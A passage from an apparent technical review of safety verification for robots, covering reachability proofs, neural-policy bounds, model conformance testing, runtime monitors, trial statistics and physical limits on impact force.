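If the check succeeds, every step starts inside the same ellipsoid, just as the rimless wheel's energy always returned to the same interval. The set of states the ellipsoid sweeps through is therefore forward-invariant.

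The calculation took 19.56 seconds. Madabushi and colleagues caution that this is not directly comparable with the times for the compass-gait walker, a different machine. The calculation was fast enough for them to repeat it while adjusting the controller, which made the verified set 4.25 times as large. They also simulated 100 walks from the edge of the original starting ellipsoid, and all stayed in the verified set for 15 footsteps.

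In simulation, the walker also appears to settle into its gait, but the proof does not cover this. The method requires coordinates in which the guard is flat, and these may not exist for every robot. The program moves the ellipsoid forward with Euler's method, which approximates continuous motion in small steps, so a strict proof would also need to bound the error from this approximation.

Tang and Althoff (2023) applied set propagation to robots in contact tasks, including collisions between a robot and a person. They used zonotopes, symmetrical shapes with flat sides that a computer can transform quickly. Borquez and colleagues say that such methods are still hard to apply efficiently to hybrid systems with nonlinear motion, and that switches chosen by the controller are also hard to include.

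### Adding a neural policy

The walkers' controllers were short formulas that could go straight into the equations. A neural network is too complicated for that, so the verifier calculates a range that contains every command the network could give for a certain set of sensor readings. It then calculates the states the body could reach under any command in that range, and uses those states to determine the set of readings for the next step.

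Errors can grow quickly around this loop. Suppose a robot is offset from its intended path by x, its policy commands u = −x, and its offset one step later is x + 0.5u. Each step halves the offset. If x starts between −1 and 1, so does u. A program that keeps only these two ranges has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 1, although the policy would command u = −1 there. It therefore calculates that the next offset is between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the calculated range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

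The program can avoid most of this error by recording how the command depends on the reading. A widely used method called CROWN calculates two linear functions of a network's input that bound its output from above and below. If these bounds keep u within 0.1 of −x, the next distance is within 0.05 of 0.5x, and the calculated range shrinks toward ±0.1. Every step still adds some error, which can build up if the robot's motion doesn't shrink it.

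*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines CROWN with Taylor models, which describe a set of states by a polynomial plus an error range. At each control update, the program bounds the network's command, then holds that command fixed while it computes the body's motion in smaller steps until the next update. Earlier tools reduced the set to a box before bounding the network, which discarded the links between variables.

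Safety remains difficult to prove over long periods. Shen and Chou extended their tests of a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor drone to as much as five times the original duration. In 42 percent of the trials, the calculated set became infinitely large, so it gave no bound on where the drone could go. Dividing the starting set into smaller pieces reduced this to 24 percent. They also found that training can make a network easier to verify, since networks penalized during training for large calculated sets had much tighter bounds and performed only slightly worse.

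The researchers used a similar approach for a contact task, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. For planning, a second network, trained on recorded pushes, predicts how the block will move, so the proof needs no explicit contact equations. The guarantee therefore covers only the learned model, and someone still has to show that the real block moves as the model predicts.

Controllers that plan while the robot moves have a similar problem. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) studied controllers that improve each command through several rounds of gradient descent, which lowers a cost function step by step. For a cart balancing a pole, the formula for a single gradient is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. Errors pass through eight rounds before the cart receives one command. Le and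 colleagues still proved that the cart, which has four state variables, and a planar drone, which has six, end up close to their targets from a range of starting states.

Cameras make verification even harder, because a proof would need a model of which images the robot could see. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) avoid modeling images by assuming a known limit on the error in the robot's estimate of its state. They find every command the controller might give for any error within that limit, then use the worst one in a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation. In one example with three state variables, an aircraft taxis at 5 m per second while a network estimates its position and heading from a wing camera. The method does not prove that the error stays within the limit, so fog or a dirty lens could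 invalidate the guarantee by making the error larger.

### Contacts with random outcomes

A proof that covers the worst outcome of every contact may be impossible, even if that outcome is very rare. In *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Xia and Cosner (2026) instead prove that, with at least a chosen probability, a system reaches its target before it reaches an unsafe state. In their model, the controller can act only at contacts, like a player who kicks a ball and waits for it to stop.

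The certificate is a function V that is never negative and meets four conditions:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least λ, a number greater than 1, at every unsafe state.
- Between contacts, V falls on average at some minimum rate.
- At each contact, the controller chooses an action that does not raise V on average.

The last two conditions apply only until the system reaches the target or V reaches λ. The probability of success is then at least 1 − 1/λ. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with one coin, cannot go into debt and plays only fair or unfavorable games. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins, because a higher chance would make the average holding more than one coin. Likewise, if λ is 20, V has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching the level of the unsafe states. Because V keeps falling on average between contacts,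 eventually either the system reaches the target or V reaches λ.

The proof also has to rule out Zeno behavior, which Xia and Cosner do using limits on how the system moves after each contact.

In two of their three examples, Xia and Cosner found V by solving for its coefficients at a grid of states, then used a separate program to check the states in between. For a simulated hopping robot, the program found an unsafe state between the grid points where the first candidate for V was 0.005 too low. They added more points near that state, and the next candidate passed.

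The researchers tested how cautious the certificates are on a problem they could also solve directly, a probe drifting through a two-dimensional field of debris. The certificate guaranteed an 80 percent chance of success in 93.6 percent of the region where the probe actually had at least that chance.

In another simulation, a controller dribbled a ball 16 m past three obstacles. When it simply aimed at the target, the ball hit an obstacle in 68 of 200 episodes. Xia and Cosner then used the certificate to check each kick and replace those that failed. With this check, the ball hit no obstacles in any of the 200 episodes, but 60 percent of the kicks had to be replaced.

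The guarantee for this task is a success rate of at least 95 percent, which allows one failure in 20 episodes. That would be far too many if the obstacles were people. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million would require a λ of a million, and a suitable V can exist only if the true risk is that low. The method also has the usual difficulty with larger systems. The ball has only four state variables, but checking one condition meant dividing its states into 580,000 boxes.

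### Proofs that cover every parameter value

The methods above normally verify a model with particular numbers in it. A theorem prover works with the symbols themselves, so one proof can cover every speed, braking rate or delay that meets stated conditions. The computer scientist André Platzer developed *differential dynamic logic* for proofs about hybrid systems, and a program called KeYmaera X checks them. A typical claim has the form

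assumptions → [(control; motion)*] safe

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means that control and motion alternate any number of times.

Take the wheeled robot again, with A as its maximum acceleration and T as the longest time between control decisions. The person writing the proof supplies a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every cycle. Here the condition is v² ≤ 2bs, which means that the robot can still stop before the obstacle. Braking preserves it. Accelerating until the next decision preserves it if

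s ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a robot moving at 1 m per second, with A at 1 m/s² and T at 0.2 seconds, may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 0.37 m away. The same proof covers a floor with a coefficient of 0.1, where the obstacle must be at least 0.95 m away.

The proof holds for any command that follows this rule. A neural network could therefore drive the robot without anyone analyzing the network's weights, as long as a separate mechanism makes the robot brake whenever the rule forbids accelerating.

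KeYmaera X reduces each proof to a small set of basic rules, so users don't have to trust a grid or a numerical search. But they often have to find the right condition themselves, and the arithmetic can become extremely slow as variables are added. The method works better for models with a few important quantities, such as a train or a vehicle approaching an obstacle, than for the full mechanics of a legged robot.

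### From verified models to a humanoid

Shen and Chou tested larger models to see how well set propagation scales. The largest was a group of six simulated drones, linked as if by springs, with 72 state variables. Their program took about 0.2 seconds to enclose two seconds of flight. The ranges for the drones' positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled flights. For a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables, the range for its hand position was about one and a half times as wide as in the samples, even after they had divided the arm's starting set into 512 pieces.

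| Model | State variables | Method | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass-gait walker | 4 | Sum of squares | Settling into a gait, using approximate equations |
| Walker with a telescoping leg | 4 | Ellipsoids | Staying near a gait indefinitely |
| Dribbled ball | 4 | Contact certificate | Reaching the target safely with at least 95 percent probability |
| Planar drone with a planning controller | 6 | Taylor models | Ending up near a target within five seconds |
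| Ten-joint arm | 40 | Taylor models | One second of motion |
| Six linked drones | 72 | Taylor models | Two seconds of flight |

A humanoid with 30 joints also has 72 state variables: an angle and a speed for each joint, plus 12 for the torso's position, orientation and velocities. So the number of variables alone does not rule out a short calculation. But unlike the drones, which touch nothing, a humanoid walks by making and breaking contact. If each foot can touch the floor at four corners, Várkonyi's way of counting contact states in two dimensions gives 65,536 combinations. In three dimensions, a corner can slide in any direction along the floor, and the hands may be touching things too.

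Two seconds is also short for a robot that has to work for hours. A proof without a time limit needs something like the forward-invariant sets used for the walkers, and the walker models had only four variables.

A VLA makes the task even harder. OpenVLA has about 7 billion weights, while one of the networks in Shen and Chou's speed tests had three hidden layers of 96 units each. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the bounds on the commands would have to cover every image the robot might see. Lin and colleagues' method for cameras does not carry over directly, because it needs a limit on the error in an estimate of the robot's state, and a VLA turns images into actions without a separate estimate. None of these proofs comes close to covering a full humanoid driven by a VLA.

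### Verifying a simpler model

One way around this gap is to verify a model that leaves out most of the body. Borquez and colleagues did this for a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, which has 12 motors. Their model has only four state variables: the torso's two floor coordinates, its heading and its forward speed. Separate modes represent walking, climbing a slope, crawling under an obstacle and crossing slippery ground.

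The model leaves out the robot's legs. The walking controller is supposed to produce the planned motion, and the model treats any difference between the planned and actual motion as a disturbance of up to 0.5 m per second. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculation took about seven hours on a grid of 980,000 points. Afterward, the robot could look up its next command in about a millisecond. It completed every hardware trial without a collision, with both a conventional walking controller and a learned one, even when people pushed it or tried to hold it back.

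In simulations with added disturbances of 0.4 m per second, the robot reached its goal in 99 percent of the trials, but only 81 percent of those were free of collisions. The figure for the best of three other planners was 48 percent. Borquez and colleagues explain that the added disturbance and the walking controller's own errors could together exceed 0.5 m per second, the limit assumed by the guarantee. The collisions were shallow, with an average maximum depth of about 5 cm, which is within the error of the grid.

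This approach leaves the connection between the two models unproved. Someone still has to show that the real legs always keep the torso within 0.5 m per second of the planned velocity, and a few successful trials cannot establish that. The simple model also has no variables for the robot tipping over, so a proof that the torso avoids every obstacle does not rule out the robot falling onto a person beside it.

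### Overriding unsafe commands

Another approach leaves the policy unverified and checks its commands while the robot runs. A *runtime safety filter* passes on the policy's command if the robot could still avoid failure afterward, and otherwise substitutes a safe command. Xia and Cosner's check on each kick works this way, and so would the rule for the wheeled robot.

Borquez and colleagues built such a filter for their simulated jumping robot from the values on the robot's grid. They gave the robot one policy that only moved it forward and another that made hops too low to clear the obstacles. The filter did not override either policy until the robot reached the edge of the safe states, then commanded a jump that cleared the obstacle. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds on average. They proved that if the model starts in a safe state, the filter keeps it within the safe states whatever the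 policy commands. The proof would also apply to a VLA.

The guarantee still depends on how well the model matches the robot's body and surroundings. Suppose the wheeled robot's filter is designed for a friction coefficient of 0.5. At 1 m per second, the robot starts braking 0.10 m from an obstacle. If the coefficient is actually 0.1, the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m per second, even though the filter worked as intended. The filter therefore needs a separate monitor to check whether the model still matches the robot.

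The filter also needs accurate measurements of the robot's state and, in Borquez and colleagues' method, a complete map of the obstacles in advance. Their proof assumes that the filter can act at every instant. A real filter that checks every 0.02 seconds lets a robot moving at 1 m per second travel 2 cm between checks, so it needs an extra margin.

A filter prevents only the failures that its designers defined. If they defined failure as the torso hitting an obstacle, the filter does not limit how hard a hand squeezes a person's arm. A filter can also stop the robot from doing its job, because if the policy keeps pushing toward an unsafe state, the robot may get stuck at the edge of the safe states.

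For a humanoid, the hardest part is finding a safe command to substitute. A wheeled robot can usually brake, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride may fall. The filter needs a model of the whole body and its contacts to compute which states the robot can still recover from and which step it should take. If the designers use a simplified model instead, they have to show that the real legs can carry out the resulting recovery step.

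## Checking that the real body behaves like the model

A proof covers a real robot only if the model includes everything the robot does. Before release, someone has to measure the robot, compare its movements with the model's predictions and widen the model wherever they disagree. Measuring parameters and running trials on hardware are established practice, but methods that link recordings or a running robot to a formal proof are still mostly research, with results on robot arms and wheeled robots.

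### Measuring the body's parameters

*Parameter identification* means estimating quantities such as mass, stiffness and friction from measurements. A scale and a tape measure are enough for some of them, but engineers have to infer others from the robot's motion. For the balancing robot, rearranging the equation of motion gives

ankle torque = mgl × lean − ml² × acceleration − damping × speed

Each moment of a recording supplies one such equation. A least-squares fit then finds the values of mgl, ml² and damping that minimize the sum of the squared errors. If the fit gives 49.05 for mgl and 2.5 for ml², the height must be 0.5 m and the mass 10 kg. The robot has to move quickly during the recording, because slow leaning is enough to estimate mgl but provides very little information about ml² and damping.

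Modeling friction usually takes more than one parameter. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) modeled the KUKA KR300, a six-jointed industrial arm. They described the friction in each joint with a constant, a term proportional to speed and a term that changes sign with the direction of motion. They fitted these terms to two recordings, which they excluded from their later tests.

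A fit like this minimizes the average error, but a safety proof requires a limit on the error at every moment. Some older methods search for parameter values that agree with every measurement to within an assumed error. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, report that on real arms this search often found no such values. Researchers then had to enlarge the assumed errors by hand and excluded some readings as outliers. A verifier should be suspicious of excluded readings, because a lifting heel or a slipping mounting would also produce outliers.

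### Enlarging the model until it contains the data

Matthias Althoff and his co-workers accept that no single set of numbers will fit. They keep a simple model and add uncertainty to it, as a range of unknown disturbances to the motion and a range of measurement errors. The model is *reachset conformant* if every measurement lies inside the reachable set that the model gives for that moment, starting from the same state and with the same commands. The work goes in a loop:

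1. Run the real robot through many movements and record its commands and sensor readings.
2. Compute the model's reachable set at every time step of every recording.
3. Check whether each reading lies inside the set for its time step.
4. If any reading lies outside, enlarge the uncertainty by the smallest amount that takes in all of them.
5. Repeat the safety proof with the enlarged model.
6. Record the robot again, and start over if the new readings fall outside.

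An unknown disturbance of at most w per step can be added to the model of the robot whose offset from its path halves at every step. From an offset of 1, the model then gives 0.5 ± w after one step, 0.25 ± 1.5w after two and 0.125 ± 1.75w after three. If the real robot's offsets are 0.53, 0.22 and 0.16, w must be at least 0.03 to cover the first reading, and that value also covers the other two. The proof can then guarantee that the offset eventually stays within about 0.06. If the safety claim allowed only 0.05, the proof would fail, and the engineers would have to improve the model or the robot.

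This model allows each reading at its own time, but no single run of the model passes through all three, because going from 0.22 to 0.16 takes a disturbance of 0.05. Lützow and colleagues call the stricter requirement, that the model can reproduce whole sequences, *trace conformance*. Reachset conformance is enough for the claim that an arm never enters a certain area, but a claim about the order of events, such as that the gripper opens only after the arm has stopped, needs trace conformance. On a simulated pendulum, they found that reachset-conformant models covered 99 percent of new tests by the weaker standard but reproduced none of the sequences.

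### Two arms striking a board

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) applied the method to real collisions. Two robot arms with three joints each, and reaches of 76 and 104 cm, struck a wooden board with a ball-shaped tip. Each arm performed each of seven movements five times, at vertical speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m per second. Each two-second run gave 2,000 measurements of position, angle and contact force.

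Their hybrid model has one mode for free motion and one for contact. In contact, the board acts like a spring and damper, with a stiffness of about 36,500 newtons per meter for the first arm. They allowed for uncertainty in the smooth motion, the sensor readings and the jump between modes. They used a computer to find model parameters, including the height at which contact begins, that kept the reachable sets small while containing all the data.

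They built the first model from ten recordings of the shorter arm, five at 0.1 and five at 0.2 m per second. The model enclosed every measurement at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m per second, speeds it had not been fitted to. It failed at 0.25 m per second, when the collision tilted the robot's mounting, an effect that neither the model nor the recordings represented.

Adding one recording at 0.25 m per second produced a model that enclosed the runs at that speed and at 0.225, but it also raised the allowance for error in the force reading from about 154 to 240 newtons. Tang and Althoff use 300 newtons as their example of a safety threshold, and a model with such a wide allowance is of little use for proving that a collision stays below it. Their task was easier within the normal speeds, where they could build one model with tighter bounds on force and another with tighter bounds on position, and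 use both.

They also added a single recording of the longer arm to the original ten. The resulting model enclosed nearly all the data from both arms, although the arms behave very differently. At 0.1 m per second, the longer arm's position left the reachable set by less than 0.2 mm for a twentieth of a second. Tang and Althoff say more recordings or a slightly larger set would fix this, and they are probably right, but the model did not meet the definition of conformance for that arm.

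The three speeds that worked lay between the two speeds in the data, and the speed that failed was higher than both. An assessor can reasonably ask for recordings at the extremes of speed, load and reach, even where the developer expects them to show nothing new.

### From simulation to hardware

Many learned policies train in a simulator, so an error in the simulated body can affect the policy as well as the proof. Liu and colleagues saw something similar with a much simpler controller. They recorded a six-jointed Schunk arm for 33 minutes and 20 seconds and fitted six models of increasing detail to the recordings. They then used an optimizer to choose the controller's settings with each model and tested those settings on the arm.

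Four of the models left out the delay between the central computer and the motors, which the researchers put at one 4-millisecond cycle in each direction. These models led to settings so aggressive that the real arm became unstable. Only the two models that included the delay led to settings that worked. The more detailed of these fitted the next recordings at once for all six joints. It also needed much less uncertainty. Its allowance for unknown acceleration in the first joint was 0.76 radians per second squared, compared with 2.20 in the simplest model.

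All six models contained the original recordings. Liu and colleagues explain that reachset conformance does not guarantee that a machine is stable when its model is, and that the tests behind the first recordings may not have excited the motion that later caused trouble. Conformance shown with one controller can therefore fail with another on the same body. The recordings that support a release should come from the final policy.

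Models are often less accurate for impacts. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2022) fitted the contact parameters of three widely used simulators to recordings of real objects. The simulators reproduced a cube landing on a table when it hardly bounced, but not when it bounced more. For a two-legged robot landing from a jump, they captured the overall motion but not the details. That accuracy may be enough to train a policy to land, but not to establish a limit on the peak force.

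Friction causes problems even when its formula fits well. In the KUKA model, friction changes very steeply as a joint passes through zero speed. This made Lützow and colleagues' bounds on the approximation error grow without limit over several time steps for some versions of the model, so they had to leave uncertainty in the motor torques out of the versions meant for longer predictions.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) points out that a soft robot's surface may not move as commanded, because the material recoils and its shape depends on how it was loaded before. Soft bodies have also been slow to simulate. Zapolsky and Drumwright tested hundreds of variations of a robot's body but kept to rigid parts, because those models ran orders of magnitude faster than deformable ones. Someone verifying a soft robot may therefore have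 a less accurate simulator and fewer simulated runs than someone verifying a rigid one.

### Checking the model while the robot runs

Recordings made before release cannot include every floor and load the robot will meet. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) adds a check that runs while the robot is in use. It starts from a safety proof in differential dynamic logic and works out which pairs of successive sensor readings the proved model could produce. A theorem prover reduces this condition to plain arithmetic that the robot's computer can evaluate in every control cycle, and proves that any readings that pass the check agree with the model.

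Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The level is x, the maximum is m, and the controller sets the inflow f at least once every ε seconds. The resulting check has three main parts:

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
- new level = old level + f × elapsed time
- elapsed time ≤ ε

If the tank holds 100 liters and contains 99.8, and the controller runs every half second, it may let in at most 0.4 liters per second. The second condition tests the physics, and a leak or a stuck valve would violate it. In practice it needs some slack for sensor noise and effects the model ignores. Checking only that the level is below 100 liters would be useless, since the tank would already have overflowed when the check failed.

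ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor, and each calls for a different response:

- A *controller monitor* is a runtime safety filter derived from the proof. It replaces any command that breaks the proved rule with a default command that the proof covers.
- A *model monitor* tests whether the last movement fits the model. If it does not, the proof no longer applies, and the robot has to switch to a fail-safe action.
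- A *prediction monitor* tests whether the current command would still be safe if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. If not, the fail-safe controller takes over before anything has gone wrong.

The wheeled robot whose model uses a friction coefficient of 0.5 when the real value is 0.1 shows why a prediction monitor matters. The robot starts to brake 10 cm from an obstacle, and 0.02 seconds later its speed should have dropped from 1 to 0.90 m per second. The measured speed is 0.98 m per second, and the monitor detects the mismatch at once. By then the robot is 8 cm from the obstacle and needs 49 cm to stop. Switching to the fallback can't help, because the fallback is to brake and the robot is already braking.

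A prediction monitor that allows for coefficients down to 0.1 would have started braking 0.51 m away. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing the allowance in advance. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model. In that case, the monitor can still trigger the fail-safe action as early as possible, but only as a best effort. They also treat frequent alarms as evidence that the model needs revision. For a robot in use, that means going back to the recordings and repeating the proof, because widening the monitor's tolerance alone would stop the alarms but leave the proof out of date.

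Later, *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extended the monitors to systems whose sensors do not reveal the whole state. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the proof to the executable program and tried the monitors on ordinary robot hardware. The proof does not cover whether the physical surroundings match the model, so the monitors check that during operation. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), by several of the same researchers, gave guarantees down to machine code for wheeled robots that follow a series of points.

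Recovery after an alarm is a separate problem. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2021) let a car leave the states that are safe in the long term, as long as it stays safe in the short term while a fallback controller brings it back. They tested this in a racing simulator.

### What clean trials support

Trials of the finished robot need no model at all. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

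(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is just under 1 percent, and after 30 it is 9.5 percent. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent.

These are weak claims for a machine that works all day. At a failure rate of 1 percent, a robot that repeats the task 1,000 times a day would fail about ten times a day. To support a rate below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one trial per minute without a break.

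Lützow and colleagues prove a bound on how often a new movement will fall outside a model fitted to n recordings. If the model has one adjustable uncertainty, the bound reduces to the 3/n rule. Each additional uncertainty makes the recordings easier to fit, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the model will cover new movements. Their KUKA model has seven, so it takes almost 1,200 recordings, rather than the 300 needed with one, to conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of new movements will fall outside it.

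From 200 recordings, the theory guarantees that the KUKA model covers at least 96.5 percent of new movements on average, and in tests it covered about 98 percent. Each movement lasted about half a second, and the researchers drew them at random from 34 longer recordings after filtering out rapid changes. These percentages therefore apply only to more of the same motion, not to a new task. The filtering could also hide the brief jolt that an impact produces.

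All these bounds assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Even honest developers can easily break both assumptions. Liu and colleagues treated every 4-millisecond instant of their recording as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 tests per joint. This is sensible for fitting a model, but neighboring tests share almost all their data, so they are not independent and 497,880 cannot be used as n in the 3/n rule.

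The choice of test conditions matters as much as the number of trials. Lützow and colleagues note that if developers design tests to strain the robot, the bound still holds, but only for that mixture of tests. The balancing robot could pass 300 trials at 10 kg and fall every time at 14 kg. Repeated attempts also weaken the inference. Suppose a developer puts ten policies through 300 trials each, and every policy has a true failure rate of 1 percent. There is about a 40 percent chance that at least one policy finishes without a failure, and the developer would naturally release that one.

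Contacts that happen rarely, or fail to happen, are especially easy to miss. Zapolsky and Drumwright show two robots that fell during a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, after an expected contact did not occur. One was turning a door handle and the other was getting up from a seat. If a walking robot scuffs its foot on average once in 1,000 steps, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 test steps will include no scuff and so will not test whether the robot recovers from one.

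It is better to test the rare event directly, using

rate of falls from scuffing = rate of scuffs × share of scuffs that end in a fall

Testers can use a raised edge to provoke 300 scuffs. If the robot survives them all, the chance that a scuff causes a failure is below about 1 percent. Long recordings of ordinary walking can show how often scuffs happen. This method works only if the provoked scuffs resemble real ones in speed, height and timing. Simulating variations of the body can help with this by showing which steps come closest to the edge.

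### Whether guarantees about physical systems are possible

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs cannot give strong guarantees about the physical world, because a proof concerns symbols in a model. Dickson also argues that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely enough for such a model.

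Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the opposite case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification. The guarantee depends on the world model, so an error in the model can invalidate the guarantee.

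Dickson's objection is not decisive for many claims about a robot's body, because the model only has to be wide enough to include the body's real behavior, not exact. Lin and colleagues make this point about perception, where an analyst can always assume errors large enough to include every error the robot will meet, though this makes the result more cautious. Similarly, a proof that assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.1 covers concrete, carpet and many wet floors without an accurate model of any of them, but the robot has to brake five times as early.

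That reply is limited because someone still has to know how wide to make the model. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.05, the wheeled robot needs more than a meter to stop, and recordings from ordinary floors can't show whether it will meet such a floor. Tang and Althoff's tilted mounting is a small example of Dickson's point, since their model could not represent its effect. Tang and Althoff found the effect because they ran the arm faster than it was built to work, and they could prove less with the wider model that resulted.

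The specification is even harder when the claim concerns injury. Engineers need a model of the arm, its motors and the plate to verify that "the hand never presses on this plate with more than 150 newtons", but they also need a model of the person to verify that "the robot never injures anyone". Pagliarani and colleagues note that guarantees on contact force are conditional on the models of contact and injury, and that acceptable limits vary with the user, the part of the body and the setting. For instance, contact near the head of a premature infant would require separate evidence.

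Dickson is therefore right about sweeping claims, but Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme can work for narrow ones. A technician could check every condition that the balancing robot's proof depends on in an afternoon. A comparable proof for a humanoid in a home would need limits on every surface it might step on, every object it might lift and every person who might lean on it.

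## Designing the body to limit harm

A verifier needs to know less about the policy if the robot's body cannot produce a dangerous force. A *physical limit* is a bound on force, speed, energy or reach that the body imposes whatever the policy commands. For example, if a motor and its gears can push a robot's hand with at most 30 newtons, no error in the policy can make the hand push steadily with 40. But each mechanism limits only some of these quantities, and some designs that soften one kind of contact make another more violent.

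### How hard a moving arm hits

A moving part with mass m and speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². If it runs into something springy, the contact compresses until it has absorbed all of this energy. For a contact with stiffness k that compresses by a distance x, this means ½kx² = ½mv², and the peak force kx is

peak force = v√(km)

The formula leaves out damping and any push from the motors, and it assumes that whatever the robot hits cannot move away.

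| Moving mass (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Stiffness (N/m) | Energy (J) | Peak force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 71 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 | 141 |
| 8, with a soft cover | 0.5 | 2,500 | 1 | 71 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 71 |

A designer can halve the force by halving the speed, but would have to cut the mass or the stiffness to a quarter to get the same reduction. The cover lowers the force because the arm stops over 2.8 cm instead of 1.4 cm, though the energy stays the same.

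*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, derives the highest permissible speed from pain thresholds. In the same spring model, a force limit F allows an energy of F²/(2k), where k is the stiffness. A limit of 100 N therefore allows 0.5 J at a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, but only 0.05 J at 100,000 N/m, which is roughly the stiffness of the upper jaw.

The mass in these formulas is the *reflected mass*, the robot's effective mass at the point of contact. It is usually well below the robot's total mass, because the joints can yield and parts near the base hardly move. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes crash tests with a 14 kg research arm, the Lightweight Robot III, in a posture where its reflected mass was about 4 kg.

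Motors can add a lot to a robot's effective mass, because gears multiply a rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. With a ratio of 100, a small rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² adds 1 kg·m² at the joint, which feels like 4 kg at a point half a meter away. With a ratio of 10, it feels like only 0.04 kg, but the motor must produce ten times the torque to push equally hard.

A person who can move away takes less force. Haddadin and colleagues include the mass M of the body part in the formula:

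peak force = v√(kmM / (m + M))

If the 8 kg arm in the table hits a 4 kg head that is free to move, the peak force is 82 N instead of 141 N. At that speed and stiffness, the force cannot exceed 100 N however heavy the robot is, and a reflected mass of 17 kg already produces 90 N. If the head is against a wall, this limit no longer applies, and a reflected mass of 200 kg produces 707 N.

Most injury data come from experiments that hold the body part in place. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) calls such data an excellent basis for safety but probably too cautious for free impacts, where the body part can move away. It also reports first experiments on a substitute for the human hand. A verifier who wants to use a higher limit for free impacts has to show that no wall, table or second robot arm can trap the person.

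### What each mechanism limits

| Mechanism | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Light arm | Energy and impact force at a given speed | Higher speeds and heavy loads |
| Low gearing | The motor's share of the reflected mass | The mass of the arm itself |
| Weak motors on a balanced arm | Steady pushing force | Pushing with a nearly straight arm |
| Slipping clutch | Torque passing through a joint | The mass beyond the clutch |
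| Compliant joint | How much of the motor's mass joins an impact | Energy stored in the joint |
| Soft cover | Impact force, until it is fully compressed | Steady pushing force |
| Rounded shape | Pressure | Total force |
| End stop | Joint angle and reach | Everything within the permitted range |

Designers can make an arm lighter by moving its motors toward the base and driving the joints with wires. *SAQIEL* (2024) describes an ultra-light arm of this kind. In one test, it struck an aluminum frame while following a planned path. The parts that hit were rigid plastic without rubber or springs, but neither the arm nor the frame was damaged. This result is consistent with a low impact force, but it is only weak evidence about whether the arm would injure a person's finger.

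Balancing an arm's weight allows it to use a weaker motor, which limits how hard it can press. In an ordinary arm, much of the motor's strength goes into holding up the arm itself. If the arm has a mass of 3 kg centered 30 cm from the shoulder, holding it level takes 8.8 N·m, so a 12 N·m motor has only 3.2 N·m left for lifting a load. When the arm pushes down, gravity adds to the motor's torque, and a hand 60 cm from the shoulder can press with 35 N. If a spring carries the arm's weight, a 3 N·m motor can lift nearly the same load but can press with only 5 N. The balanced arm also stays in place when the power fails, if it isn't holding anything. A counterweight can replace the spring but adds moving mass. For this arm, 9 kg placed 10 cm behind the shoulder would raise the inertia by about a third.

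A slipping clutch lets a joint turn once the torque reaches a set value. A clutch set to 15 N·m limits the steady force to 30 N half a meter from the joint, but allows 150 N at 10 cm, where a hand could get caught. In a collision, the clutch partly disconnects the motor, but the parts beyond the clutch still hit with their full mass.

Haddadin and colleagues measured the effect of a related device, a tool mount that breaks away when the contact force exceeds a threshold. The 54 kg industrial robot with this mount produced lower head-injury scores than the 14 kg research arm. Only the mount and the striking piece, which together weighed 1.4 kg, took part in the impact.

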